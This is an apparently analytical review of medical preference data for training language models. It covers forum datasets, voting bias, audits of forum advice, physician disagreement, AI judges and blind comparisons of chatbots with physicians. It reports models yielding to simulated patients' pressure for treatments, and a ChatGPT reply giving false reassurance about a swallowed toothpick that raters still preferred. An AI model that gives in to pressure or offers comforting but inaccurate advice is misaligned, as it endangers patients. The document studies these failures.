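| | r/AskDocs | r/medical_advice |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2020 to May 2022 | October 2011 to March 2023 |
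| Posts (questions) | 177,850 | 194,678 |
| Comments | 426,854 | 528,383 |
| Comments by tagged medical professionals | 127,013 (29.8%), all counted as physicians | 55,296 (10.5%) |
| Comments by physicians alone | not separated | 11,204 (2.1%) |

Gupta calls all the tagged professionals physicians, but the tags include "clinical psychologist", so physicians' true share is probably somewhat below 29.8%. On r/medical_advice, nurses wrote more than half of the professionals' comments and students more than a tenth. Zhao and colleagues put the professionals' share at 12%, which fits only if one leaves out about 57,000 comments in none of their three tag groups.

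They found that verified medical professionals wrote only 108 of the posts on r/medical_advice, or 0.1%. Posts there are questions and the advice appears in the comments, so this means that few professionals go there for advice. It doesn't measure how much of the advice comes from professionals.

To get a tag on r/medical_advice, a user uploads a photo of a work badge next to a handwritten username. The photo is decent evidence that the user works in health care, but it doesn't show that they have a current license or know the relevant specialty. Zhao and colleagues don't consider the process robust.

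On r/AskDocs, 1,641 tagged physicians wrote an average of 77 comments each. Any habit shared by the most active physicians, such as bluntness or a readiness to recommend scans, will recur throughout a dataset built from the forum. Physicians' presence there has grown since the period from 2013 to 2018, when they wrote 12% of comments, according to an earlier analysis cited by Gupta.

On r/AskDocs, 50.1% of questions got a reply from someone other than the person who asked, and 35.3% got one from a physician. Physicians therefore replied to about 70% of the questions that got any reply. The unanswered questions provide no answers for supervised fine-tuning or preference pairs.

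The people asking don't resemble patients in general. Among posts that gave an age, 70% concerned people aged 20 to 39 and only 2.2% concerned people aged 60 or over, who have far more illness. Only 19% of posts mentioned race, and 81% of those were by white users. SHP narrows the selection further by including only posts with a score of at least 10. The average score of a post on r/medical_advice was 2. If r/AskDocs is at all similar, SHP contains the unusual questions that caught readers' attention and very few ordinary ones.

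### What a vote measures

Most voters on a medical forum aren't physicians, even where physicians write many of the answers. In June 2022, r/AskDocs had more than 395,000 members, and its 1,641 tagged physicians made up about 0.4%. Even if each physician voted ten times as often as other members, physicians would cast only about 4% of the votes. A high score on a physician's reply mainly shows that lay readers liked it.

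Readers can like an answer for reasons that work against accuracy. Lamurias, Sousa and Couto (2020), in *Generating Biomedical Question Answering Corpora from Q&A Forums*, collected answers that cited scientific articles. The answers came from two Stack Exchange sites and Reddit's nutrition community. They noticed that readers sometimes didn't value answers with many citations, because shorter answers are easier to understand. They also note that Stack Exchange lets only established users vote on answers, while anyone with an account can vote on Reddit.

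Votes also affect later votes. Reddit uses them to decide which comments to show first, so an early lead brings more readers, who bring more votes. Stanford's dataset card also warns that a high score, which is public, makes further upvotes more likely. It cites *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013), an experiment in which researchers gave randomly chosen new comments on a social news site a fake first vote. A fake upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised final scores by 25% on average. Readers tended to correct fake downvotes, which had no lasting effect on average. Because the researchers chose the comments at random, the extra upvotes must have come from the fake vote rather than from better comments.

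The SHP rule doesn't remove this effect. Suppose two equally good comments would each have finished with 20 votes, but the later one gets a lucky early upvote and finishes with 25. SHP would label the later one as better. Requiring twice the other comment's score would exclude the pair, and the *VPO* method, which turns vote counts into probabilities, would give the later comment only a 55% chance of being better. Both remedies work for an average boost, but neither would catch a comment that gained a much larger lead by luck. The experiment took place on a news site, so the effect could be larger or smaller where people discuss symptoms.

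### The overall quality of forum advice

Researchers who have checked forum advice have mostly found it better than its reputation. In *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*, Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016) selected 25 threads about diabetes, HIV and chickenpox from Reddit, the parenting site Mumsnet and the health site Patient. Seventeen people, eight of them doctors, scored the threads from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on accuracy, completeness, how sensible the replies were, whether a reader would act appropriately, and how useful the person asking would find the thread. A thread's total could range from 5 to 25.

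Of the 78 complete assessments, 63 (81%) had a total of 15 or less, and only three had more than 20. Doctors did 58 of the 79 assessments (one was incomplete), so the good result can't be explained by lay assessors missing errors. Assessors rated the information seriously incomplete in 18 assessments and somewhat or very inaccurate in 11. But the study was small, and the researchers picked the threads themselves from those with at least two replies.

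*Accuracy of online discussion forums on common childhood ailments* (Farrell, 2018) checked individual pieces of advice from two parenting forums, BabyCenter and WhattoExpect, against four reference works that summarize medical evidence. Farrell, a librarian, collected six months of questions from the forums. The references wholly or partly supported 54.1% of the advice on BabyCenter and wholly or partly contradicted 16.2%. On WhattoExpect, the corresponding figures were 47.2% and 6.3%. The references had no evidence on most of the remaining advice, which was often about natural remedies.

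Of the advice that the references either supported or contradicted, about 23% was wrong on BabyCenter and 12% on WhattoExpect. Accuracy varied widely by topic, with about 90% of the advice on colds and congestion agreeing with the evidence, compared with 66% of the advice on bowel movements. Farrell coded all the advice alone, without a clinician, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. But the result is in line with an earlier study that Farrell cites, of a type 2 diabetes forum for retired people, in which 74% of the advice fully agreed with guidelines and 9% was inaccurate or potentially misleading.

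These results are good for a parent who compares several replies, but less reassuring for SFT, because the 12% or 23% that is wrong would also be in the training data.

### Advice about serious symptoms

Forums do worse when a question contains a sign of serious illness. *Analysis of Answers to Queries among Anonymous Users with Gastroenterological Problems* (Kamiński, Borger and colleagues, 2020) covers 2,717 threads about digestive problems on a large Polish forum with little moderation. Two of the researchers independently classified 3,550 replies, and a gastroenterologist settled the 316 cases that needed a further opinion. They judged 35.4% of the replies rational, 19.5% neutral and 4.4% harmful. The other 40.6% either didn't address the problem or proposed nothing.

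Among replies that gave advice, about 60% were rational and 7% harmful. The 60% figure overstates how much medical knowledge the replies showed, because the researchers counted every recommendation to see a doctor as rational. Such recommendations made up almost half of the rational replies, and although they may be excellent advice, giving them takes no medical knowledge. At least 22 replies advertised a brand of probiotic, and a developer would need to filter these out.

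Harmful advice was more common in threads that mentioned an alarm symptom, such as blood in the stool or weight loss, where it could do the most damage. Of the 159 answered threads that mentioned one, 42 (26%) received at least one harmful reply, compared with about 4% of the other answered threads. After the researchers adjusted for other features of the question, the odds of a harmful reply were about six times as high when the person mentioned blood in the stool.

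Some of this gap follows from the definition of harm. The researchers classed a reply as harmful if it overlooked an alarm symptom, and a reply can't overlook a symptom that nobody mentioned. But a training dataset in which only 4% of replies are harmful could still be unsafe if those replies cluster around bleeding and weight loss, because the model would be trained on the worst examples for the questions where bad advice could delay a cancer diagnosis.

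Cole and colleagues found less danger. In three of their 79 assessments, the assessor thought the thread might lead someone to put their health at risk, but other assessors of the same threads disagreed. Their questions about chickenpox and living with diabetes were mostly less urgent than questions about rectal bleeding, and their assessors judged each thread as a whole, so a good reply could make up for a bad one.

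### Whole threads and top comments

A parent on Mumsnet asked whether five months was too young to expose a baby to chickenpox on purpose. Some parents saw little harm in it, while others warned that it was dangerous. The parent concluded that the ideal age to catch the disease was two to six years, which suggests that the warnings had worked. The doctors who assessed the thread for Cole and colleagues still disagreed about it, giving it totals of 10 (good), 15 and 23 (nearly the worst possible). One assessor commented that the parent had come to the right conclusion, while the doctor who gave it 23 thought the thread could lead to a dangerous decision.

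So a thread can contain bad advice and still leave the reader well informed. Training data usually loses this protection. MedRedQA keeps only one reply. SHP compares only comments that answer the post directly, so a false claim can enter the dataset without a correction posted underneath it. If the correction also answers the post directly, the two can be paired, but votes then determine which one a model learns to prefer.

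An audit of highly voted comments is therefore more relevant for training than an audit of threads. Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues (2023) came close to such an audit in *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. They took 300 posts with photos from two Reddit communities, r/SkinCareAddiction and r/DermatologyQuestions, and selected the most upvoted comment on each post that offered a diagnosis. Three board-certified dermatologists then made their own diagnoses and graded the comments.

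The comments averaged 3.28 out of 5 for accuracy, slightly above the middle of the scale, and about 2.3 out of 5 for being misleading or dangerous, where 5 is the worst. In 31% of cases, the comment named a diagnosis that none of the three dermatologists had given. Moderation wouldn't necessarily catch such mistakes, because the communities' rules ask users to report harmful advice but tell them not to report advice that is "well-intended but incorrect".

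The 31% is only a rough error rate. All three dermatologists gave the same diagnosis for only 52.3% of the posts, so a photo and a few lines of history often weren't enough to settle the diagnosis, and some of the unmatched comments may have been right. But two features of the design make the comments look better than they were. A comment counted as matching if it agreed with any one of the three dermatologists, even when the other two thought it wrong. The dermatologists could also see the comment while making their own diagnoses, which may have drawn them toward it.

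Because the researchers took the top comment that named a diagnosis, they passed over any higher-scoring comment that only told the person to see a dermatologist. The dermatologists recommended such a visit in 88.6% of their assessments, so the most popular advice in these threads may have been better than the most popular diagnosis.

### Votes compared with accuracy

None of these four audits graded a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same question, so they can't show whether votes favor accuracy. Top diagnoses could average 3.28 because votes are useless, or because votes raised the average from something much lower.

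Lamurias and colleagues tested whether a search engine, given the title of a forum question, could find the articles that the answers cited, and repeated the test with increasingly high minimum vote counts. On the Medical Sciences site, the retrieval score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.035 with a minimum of one vote, 0.027 with a minimum of seven and 0.040 with a minimum of ten, which left only 73 of the 1,332 questions. On the Biology site, the score was slightly lower with a minimum of ten votes than with a minimum of one. These changes are small and inconsistent. Even a clear trend would have shown only that popular answers cite articles that are easy to find from the question, not that the answers are correct.

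The *MedScore* results suggest that automated fact-checking isn't yet reliable enough for scoring thousands of answers and comparing the results with their votes. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues split answers into separate claims, checked each one, and reported the percentage that passed. They did this for their 300 physicians' replies, which a language model had first rewritten to be clearer and more empathetic, and for answers from the general public on Yahoo! Answers.

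| Method of checking claims | Rewritten physicians' replies | Yahoo! answers |
|---|---|---|
| Passages retrieved from medical literature | 63% | 61% |
| GPT-4o's own knowledge | 70% | 82% |
| Own knowledge of OpenBioLLM, a medical model | 95% | 92% |

The choice of checker changed the physicians' score by up to 32 points, far more than the difference between physicians and the public under any one checker. With GPT-4o as the checker, the public scored higher. The physicians' replies may not have been less accurate, because a claim can fail when the search finds no relevant passage or when the claim makes sense only for the particular patient. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one might do better. But a method that can't reliably tell physicians' replies from Yahoo! answers is unlikely to detect a modest effect of votes.

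In a simple, direct test, physicians could read pairs of r/AskDocs comments from SHP, without seeing the scores, dates or professional tags, and choose the more accurate comment in each. With 400 pairs from separate posts, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. If physicians agreed with the votes half the time, the votes would carry no information about accuracy, and if they agreed less often, a model tuned on the votes would tend to become less accurate. Pairs in which an untagged user had outscored a physician would be the most revealing.

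## How far physicians agree with one another, with lay users and with AI judges

Physicians can correct users' labels only if they broadly agree on which answers are better. In the relabeling by Lyu and colleagues, two physicians agreed with each other about 70% of the time, and physicians agreed with the original labels 60 to 64% of the time.

### Physicians relabel users' choices

Most of the 7,034 pairs in that study came from Chatbot Arena, a website where a person types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The rest came from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators compared answers to other people's questions. All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of the pairs. Their overall kappa was 0.47, and kappa between any two of the three sets of labels was between 0.42 and 0.51, so the overall figure wasn't the result of one unusual set.

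The 111 physicians ranged from attending to chief, and the largest groups were in surgery and internal medicine. Their work, including their review of the rubrics, cost only $2.16 per pair. More thorough work costs far more, as with *ClinConsensus*, for which physicians spent 8 to 16 hours writing each case and others spent 2 to 4 hours reviewing it.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the gap between physicians and users to "systematic differences between clinical and lay preferences", but they didn't test this explanation. Users may instead have been less careful. The earlier reliability estimate assumed that users judge the same thing as physicians but make more mistakes, which implies that two users judging the same pair would agree only about 57% of the time. If users actually agreed about 70% of the time, as physicians do, carelessness couldn't explain the gap, and users must be applying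 a different standard. Arena votes don't show how often users agree, because only one person votes on each conversation.

The Arena users also had an advantage over the physicians, because they had asked the questions and knew what they wanted to find out. Some of them may have been clinicians themselves, since one of the Arena collections consists of expert prompts. The 60 to 64% therefore reflects several kinds of disagreement and doesn't measure how much medical training changes people's preferences.

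### Clinicians who vote on their own questions

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Chatbot Arena in which clinicians vote on answers to their own questions. Most log in with a verified professional account or a US provider number. By November 1, 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes on 12 models, all of which are now old. They could choose either answer, call a tie or reject both. Half the votes took less than 55 seconds, though the average was 2.5 minutes.

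Clinicians gave a reason for only 153 of the votes. Wu and colleagues had a language model sort these reasons into groups. About a third were about depth and detail, about a fifth were about accuracy and clinical validity, and about a tenth were about references and up-to-date guidelines. The paper's abstract ranks clarity above accuracy, but accuracy comes second in the results. For questions about communicating with patients, 60% of the reasons were about presentation and clarity.

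These figures don't show that clinicians care more about detail than about accuracy. A clinician can cite accuracy only after noticing that one answer is less accurate. If both answers were correct in 80% of comparisons, accuracy could decide all the rest and still account for only a fifth of the reasons. Clinicians may also miss errors, since people often ask questions because they don't know the answer. Wu and colleagues warn that persuasive but incorrect answers could win too many votes.

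Each clinician on MedArena votes on a different question, so the votes don't show how often clinicians agree. HealthBench provides much better evidence on that.

### Agreement on HealthBench criteria

Language models generated most of HealthBench's conversations. Physicians wrote its criteria and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a reply should avoid. An AI grader decides which criteria a reply meets.

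Physicians sometimes disagree even on narrow questions, such as whether an answer tells the person to seek emergency care, which ought to be easier to agree on than which of two answers is better. To test agreement, OpenAI asked physicians to judge model answers against 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed the resulting 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged the same answer against the same criterion, and they disagreed 22.5% of the time.

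After correcting for chance, physicians agreed no better on rubric criteria than on choices between whole answers, although their raw agreement was higher (77.5% against 70%). The physicians judging criteria marked them as met 77% of the time, so they would have agreed on about 65% of cases by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.37. The comparison is rough, since the physicians and the answers were different, but it gives no sign that rubrics remove much of the disagreement.

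OpenAI reported agreement between physicians of 55 to 75%, which is lower because it used a different measure, macro F1. An F1 score combines the share of a grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of met criteria that the grader finds. Macro F1 averages this with the same score for "not met", so mistakes on the rarer verdict count for more. The AI grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.71 against physicians, which is within the range of 0.57 to 0.73 that physicians scored against one another, depending on the theme.

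### Why physicians split

Borgohain and Mariathas estimated how much of the variation in physicians' verdicts came from each source. Differences in physicians' general strictness accounted for 2.4%, differences between criteria for 15.8%, and the particular case for the remaining 81.8%. The 81.8% overstates the disagreement because it includes variation that physicians agree about, such as when one answer clearly meets a criterion and another clearly fails it. Two physicians judging the same case disagree on about 22% of verdicts, and the within-case variance is half of that, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement makes up about 61% of it.

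The 2.4% is the more useful result for a developer because it means few physicians are consistently harsh or lenient, so screening them out would achieve very little. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. However, this analysis would not detect a careless physician who marked a typical share of criteria as met.

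Missing information made a bigger difference. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged many of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty involved. Disagreement was 28.0% where the user had left out important details or phrased something ambiguously, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. One plausible reason is that physicians can agree that an answer should admit what medicine doesn't know, but fill in a patient's missing details differently. If the person with the sore throat doesn't give an age, one physician may picture a healthy adult and another a small child.

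Even so, these tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may arise because the same physician can judge a case differently on different occasions. No physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

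### Different ideas of a complete answer

Physicians also differ over what belongs in a rubric. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and found errors in the originals. One rubric awarded 7 points for stopping a medication and deducted 10 for the same thing. Another deducted 8 points for giving desirable first-aid instructions. More than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from HealthBench itself. They attribute the contradictions to physicians who wrote criteria for the same conversation without reconciling them.

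In *ClinConsensus*, physicians from leading Chinese hospitals wrote their own answers to 285 cases, and other physicians graded the answers against each case's 30 criteria. The answers met an average of 10.2 criteria, or 34%. A criterion counts as unmet if the answer doesn't mention it, so an answer can score low without being wrong. The physicians who wrote the criteria listed everything that might matter, while those who answered chose what to tell the patient. A model trained to meet such criteria will tend to write longer answers than a physician would.

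Physicians seem to rarely write criteria that are plainly false. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, used a language model to check criteria against published guidelines. The criteria came from HealthBench Professional, a later test built from clinicians' real chats. Guidelines supported 881 of the 985 clinical criteria (89%) and contradicted 28 (3%). This suggests that physicians differ more in what they emphasize than in what they believe, though a criterion can agree with a guideline and still not suit the patient.

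### Specialty, seniority and country

There is little evidence that physicians' specialties have much effect on how they judge answers. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement rates on questions from 26 specialties, and none of the 300-odd pairwise differences was statistically significant. Among specialties with several hundred cases or more, ophthalmology had one of the highest rates, at 25%, while family medicine had 21%. Physicians agreed no more often on questions from their own field, but this test was weak because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), specialists scored analyses of cases in their field slightly lower than other physicians did, but the difference wasn't significant.

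A physician's specialty may affect whether they are willing to choose a winner. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared software that simulates a patient. The gastroenterologist among them called 22 of 41 comparisons a tie, mostly on problems outside gastroenterology. Agreement among the three was much higher on the other 19. Forcing the gastroenterologist to pick a winner every time would have added 22 labels based on little expertise.

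Seniority has received less study. In *MedSonor* (2026), a test of models that interpret clinical audio, several physicians judged the same 18 comparisons. The two attending physicians agreed with each other 52.9% of the time, residents with one another 59.8%, and attendings with residents 60.3%. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is far larger than these differences. One can say only that the attendings showed no sign of converging on a shared view.

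The country a rubric assumes can affect scores. One of the conversations that Hisada and colleagues adapted involved acute chest pain, and its criteria assumed that the patient was in Brazil. Answers gained points for giving Brazilian emergency numbers and lost points for not suggesting aspirin. An answer from Claude Opus 5.5 that gave Japan's ambulance number, 119, scored 0.51 against a direct translation of the rubric and 0.84 against the version adapted for Japan. Of 54 answers from 18 models, none met the translated criterion about calling for help, while 48 met the adapted one.

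The effect went well beyond phone numbers. Where the conversation needed no changes, adapting criteria to Japanese practice reversed 25.5% of the verdicts on those criteria, while the AI grader reversed 7.3% of its verdicts when it marked unchanged criteria a second time. Pooling votes from physicians in several countries would not produce a better label in such cases, because the result would depend on which country supplied the most physicians, and patients elsewhere would get the wrong phone number.

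### Early AI judges

In 2024, two projects used GPT-4 to label medical answers and compared its labels with people's. GPT-4 is long out of date, but both comparisons have weaknesses that matter for newer AI judges too.

In *Hippocrates*, Acikgoz, İnce and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 choose the best of three answers to each patient question from iCliniq, one from a doctor and two from chatbots. Labeling the dataset of 15,258 samples cost $120, or less than a cent each. Two doctors then labeled 250 samples under the same instructions.

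| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the first doctor | 68.9% | 0.376 |
| GPT-4 and the second doctor | 83.6% | 0.672 |
| The two doctors | 70.8% | 0.416 |

Acikgoz and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could mimic doctors' preferences and might make their labels unnecessary. But the two doctors disagreed on 29.2% of the samples. If each label was a choice between two answers, as the kappas imply, GPT-4 must have agreed with exactly one doctor in each of these disagreements. Its overall agreement was 68.9% with the first doctor and 83.6% with the second, so it must have agreed with the second in about three-quarters of them. GPT-4 would have looked mediocre if the researchers had consulted only the first doctor, and excellent if they had consulted only the second. A model tuned on GPT-4's labels would mostly learn the second doctor's preferences.

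Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *UltraMedical*, had GPT-4 rank answers to about 100,000 biomedical questions. Three experts, drawn from clinicians, graduate students and researchers, checked 1,000 of the resulting pairs. They kept 777 and reversed GPT-4's choice in 163 of those, so they agreed with GPT-4 on 79% of the pairs they kept. This figure probably overstates GPT-4's accuracy, because the voting page showed GPT-4's scores and explanations, and the instructions invited the experts to consult them before voting.

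### Current AI judges

How well a current model agrees with clinicians depends mostly on the question. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models give in when a simulated emergency patient presses for a treatment. Two clinicians read 95 of the conversations and agreed almost perfectly on whether the model had given in (kappa 0.94). A panel of three AI judges agreed with the clinicians just as well (kappas 0.96 and 0.94). Judging whether a model gave in takes careful reading but little medical knowledge.

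Hisada and colleagues compared nine AI graders with physicians' verdicts on 997 rubric criteria. A version of the open-weight model Qwen3.8 with its reasoning mode turned off agreed with the physicians best, with a kappa of 0.70, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored slightly lower. Two physicians who graded the same answers had a kappa of only 0.51 with each other, and all nine AI graders did better than that on the study's main measure.

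The best AI grader seems to have been about as reliable as one physician. The researchers compared each physician with one other physician, but compared the AI graders with final verdicts that a group had settled after discussion, so the agreement rates don't show that the AI graders were better. The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria. On the rest, the final verdict matched one of them, so the average physician matched the final verdicts about 88% of the time (75.6% plus half of 24.4%). The best AI grader matched about 85%, but the physicians had an advantage because their own votes helped to determine the verdicts.

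*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5) with physicians on five sets of diagnosis and treatment cases. Each judge scored answers using the same rubric as the physicians.

| Cases | Agreement between physicians | Best AI judge's agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Published diagnostic puzzles | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
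| Teaching cases | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Emergency department patients | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Treatment decisions | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

The last column overstates how well any one judge did overall, because no single model was best throughout. On the cases with the 19-point rubric, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time, GPT-5 30% and Claude 28%. Claude was the harshest judge on the published puzzles and the most lenient on the emergency patients. A developer would have needed some physicians' scores to know which judge to use.

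A small number of physicians' scores can also improve an AI judge. Buckley and colleagues further trained a 32-billion-parameter open model on between 2 and 46 physician-scored cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points, and equaled or exceeded the agreement between physicians on three. Giving the same model a few scored examples in its prompt didn't help consistently. But the trained judge learns the habits of the particular physicians who supplied the scores, including any leniency.

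AI judges do much worse at noticing what an answer has left out. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, asked three models to identify incomplete answers to patients' questions. The clearest test used 540 answers about pregnancy and young people's mental health, in which clinicians had marked any harmful omissions. Given a complete and an incomplete answer picked at random, the best judge scored the complete one higher 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

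Even when the AI judges and the clinicians both called an answer incomplete, they identified the same omissions only 24.6% of the time. In one case, a clinician noted that an answer about exercise in pregnancy didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the AI judge flagged the lack of a warning about conditions such as preeclampsia. The strongest model tested was GPT-5 Mini, so newer judges may do better, but the result gives reason to doubt any judge that researchers have tested only on its overall verdicts.

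Newer models can also be too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians had a kappa of 0.47 on 50 answers to questions that lacked important details. GPT-5.5 agreed less with the stricter clinician (kappa 0.26) and approved 17 answers that this clinician had not. Accepting an answer only if all four AI judges approved it cut these errors roughly in half and raised kappa to 0.56, but using Grok alone did about as well.

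How well an AI judge agrees with people can depend as much on the material as on the choice of model. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) includes a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with people when checking medical concepts (kappa 0.78). When the researchers altered the concepts, kappa fell to 0.24.

Many developers do very little to check AI judges against human experts. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 studies that used AI judges in health care. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the other 36 had a median of three. Li and colleagues worry most about judges that have the same gaps in medical knowledge as the models they grade. If both models lack information about a dangerous drug interaction, the judge will approve an answer that leaves it out, and training on the judge's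 labels will reinforce the omission.

### Keeping disagreement or resolving it

Lyu and colleagues settled disagreements by majority vote, so in about 3,150 of their 7,034 pairs, a two-to-one split became a label that looks as certain as a unanimous one. Borgohain and Mariathas favor keeping every label, so that a test can distinguish a model that got something wrong from one that agreed with the minority of physicians. Developers can also use every label in training. The *VPO* formula for vote counts, with its constant set to 1, would give the preferred answer a target probability of 0.80 after a unanimous vote and 0.60 after a two-to-one split.

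Keeping each physician's label makes most sense when physicians have different priorities. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians tagged whether choices in 50 clinical cases promoted, violated or did not affect particular values. They agreed on only 59% of tags. If physicians often disagree about which values a decision serves, they are unlikely to agree on which decision is best. A majority vote would then hide a choice that arguably belongs to the patient.

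Other disagreements deserve less weight. If physicians would change their own answers a week later, as the pathologists often did, a split vote is weak evidence of their considered views. Having physicians relabel 500 pairs to test this would cost about $200, at $24 an hour and a minute per pair. Where physicians split because the question lacks an important detail, it is better to add the detail or include an answer that asks for it.

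Errors of fact need a different approach. Suppose two of three physicians prefer answer B to the sore-throat question because it lists the warning signs, and the third prefers A because B makes a false claim about the tablets. A majority vote would train the model to prefer B despite its false claim. Keeping the split vote only weakens this effect, since B's target is still 0.60. Hisada and colleagues had a group that included physicians review and settle each disagreement. This takes longer than counting votes, but it gives the physician who noticed the error a chance to persuade the others.

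## What raters reward in blind comparisons of medical answers

In a blind comparison, raters judge answers to the same question without knowing who wrote them. Researchers have often used this method to compare physicians' answers with chatbots', and raters have usually preferred the chatbots'. Preference tuning relies on the same kind of judgment, so whatever sways raters in these studies probably also affects the labels used to train a model.

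### ChatGPT and physicians on r/AskDocs

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues set the pattern for this research in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023). They took a random sample of 195 questions that physicians had answered on r/AskDocs in October 2022 and put each to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. Three clinicians from a team of five read each question with both replies, in random order and without revealing phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence". The clinicians chose the better reply, then rated both for quality of information and for empathy.

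The clinicians preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. In the Bradley-Terry model, that is a reward lead of 1.3.

| | Physicians | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 52 words | 211 words |
| Average quality (1 to 5) | 3.26 | 4.13 |
| Replies of good or very good quality | 22.1% | 78.5% |
| Replies of less than acceptable quality | 27.2% | 2.6% |
| Average empathy (1 to 5) | 2.15 | 3.65 |
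| Empathetic or very empathetic replies | 4.6% | 45.1% |

The clinicians didn't always prefer the answer they rated higher for quality. One person had run into a metal bar and had a lump on the head, a headache and a sore neck. The physician listed eight warning signs and said to rush to the emergency room if any of them appeared within 24 hours. The three clinicians rated this reply 4.67 for quality and ChatGPT's 4.33, but all of them preferred ChatGPT's, which they rated 4.67 for empathy against the physician's 2.33. A label that recorded only their preference would omit the physician's higher quality rating.

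Another person had swallowed a toothpick. The physician and ChatGPT both advised seeking care if symptoms developed, but ChatGPT added that without symptoms it was safe to assume the toothpick had passed through the digestive system. That is false reassurance, because a toothpick can lodge in the gut and cause trouble later. All three clinicians still preferred ChatGPT's reply, and rated its quality at 4.67 against 3.33 for the physician's.

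### Length, accuracy and unpaid physicians

ChatGPT's replies were four times as long as the physicians', and Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have mistaken length for empathy. When they looked only at physicians' replies longer than the median, the preference for ChatGPT fell to 71.4%. For the longest quarter, it fell to 62.0%, which cuts the reward lead from 1.3 to 0.5.

Even in that comparison, many of the physicians' replies were probably much shorter than ChatGPT's, since the longest quarter starts at about 62 words. Physicians who write more may also take more care, so part of the improvement may come from effort rather than length.

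Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, tested the length objection more directly. They asked three chatbots to answer 200 cancer questions from r/AskDocs and keep to 125 words, the average length of the physicians' replies there. Six cancer and palliative care physicians rated the replies blind, three to each reply. They rated medical accuracy separately, unlike the raters in the study by Ayers and colleagues.

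| | Physicians | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 125 | 136 | 140 | 198 |
| Medical accuracy (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.31 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Completeness (1 to 5) | 2.89 | 3.21 | 3.53 | 3.66 |
| Overall empathy (1 to 5) | 2.43 | 3.17 | 3.28 | 3.62 |

GPT-4 beat the physicians on every rating with replies of nearly the same average length, so length can't explain all of the chatbots' advantage, although the physicians' replies varied far more in length. GPT-4's lead was twice as large for empathy as for accuracy. GPT-3.5 led the physicians by 0.74 points on empathy but only 0.15 on accuracy, and the accuracy lead wasn't statistically significant. Someone choosing between a physician and GPT-3.5 could easily have picked the chatbot for its warmth alone.

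A commentary, JournalFeed's *ChatGPT vs Physician Message Responses*, objected that the raters in the first study were also its coauthors. The same was true of Chen and colleagues' study. Blankson (2026), in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, instead reports rankings by 52 physicians recruited through professional networks. They preferred GPT-4 to r/AskDocs physicians in 118 of 150 comparisons (79%), nearly the same share as in the first study. The sample was small, and more than half of the raters had under five years' experience, but coauthorship probably doesn't explain the preference for chatbots.

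The choice of comparison group is a more serious weakness. Physicians on r/AskDocs are volunteers who may answer in a spare minute, and a quarter of the replies in the original sample had 17 words or fewer. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*, Martyn Thomas, a professor of information technology, pointed out that neither the chatbot nor the physicians had the patient's medical history. A physician who knows the patient could use that history.

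Physicians sometimes win, as in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), where they outperformed ChatGPT at real-world counselling about medicines even though their median answer was 77 words long and ChatGPT's was 186. However, the blinding failed. The three evaluators had different levels of expertise, but each recognized at least 69 of the 70 chatbot answers as AI-written. The physicians may have given better answers, but the evaluators may also have marked ChatGPT down because they recognized it.

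### Newer models and ten separate ratings

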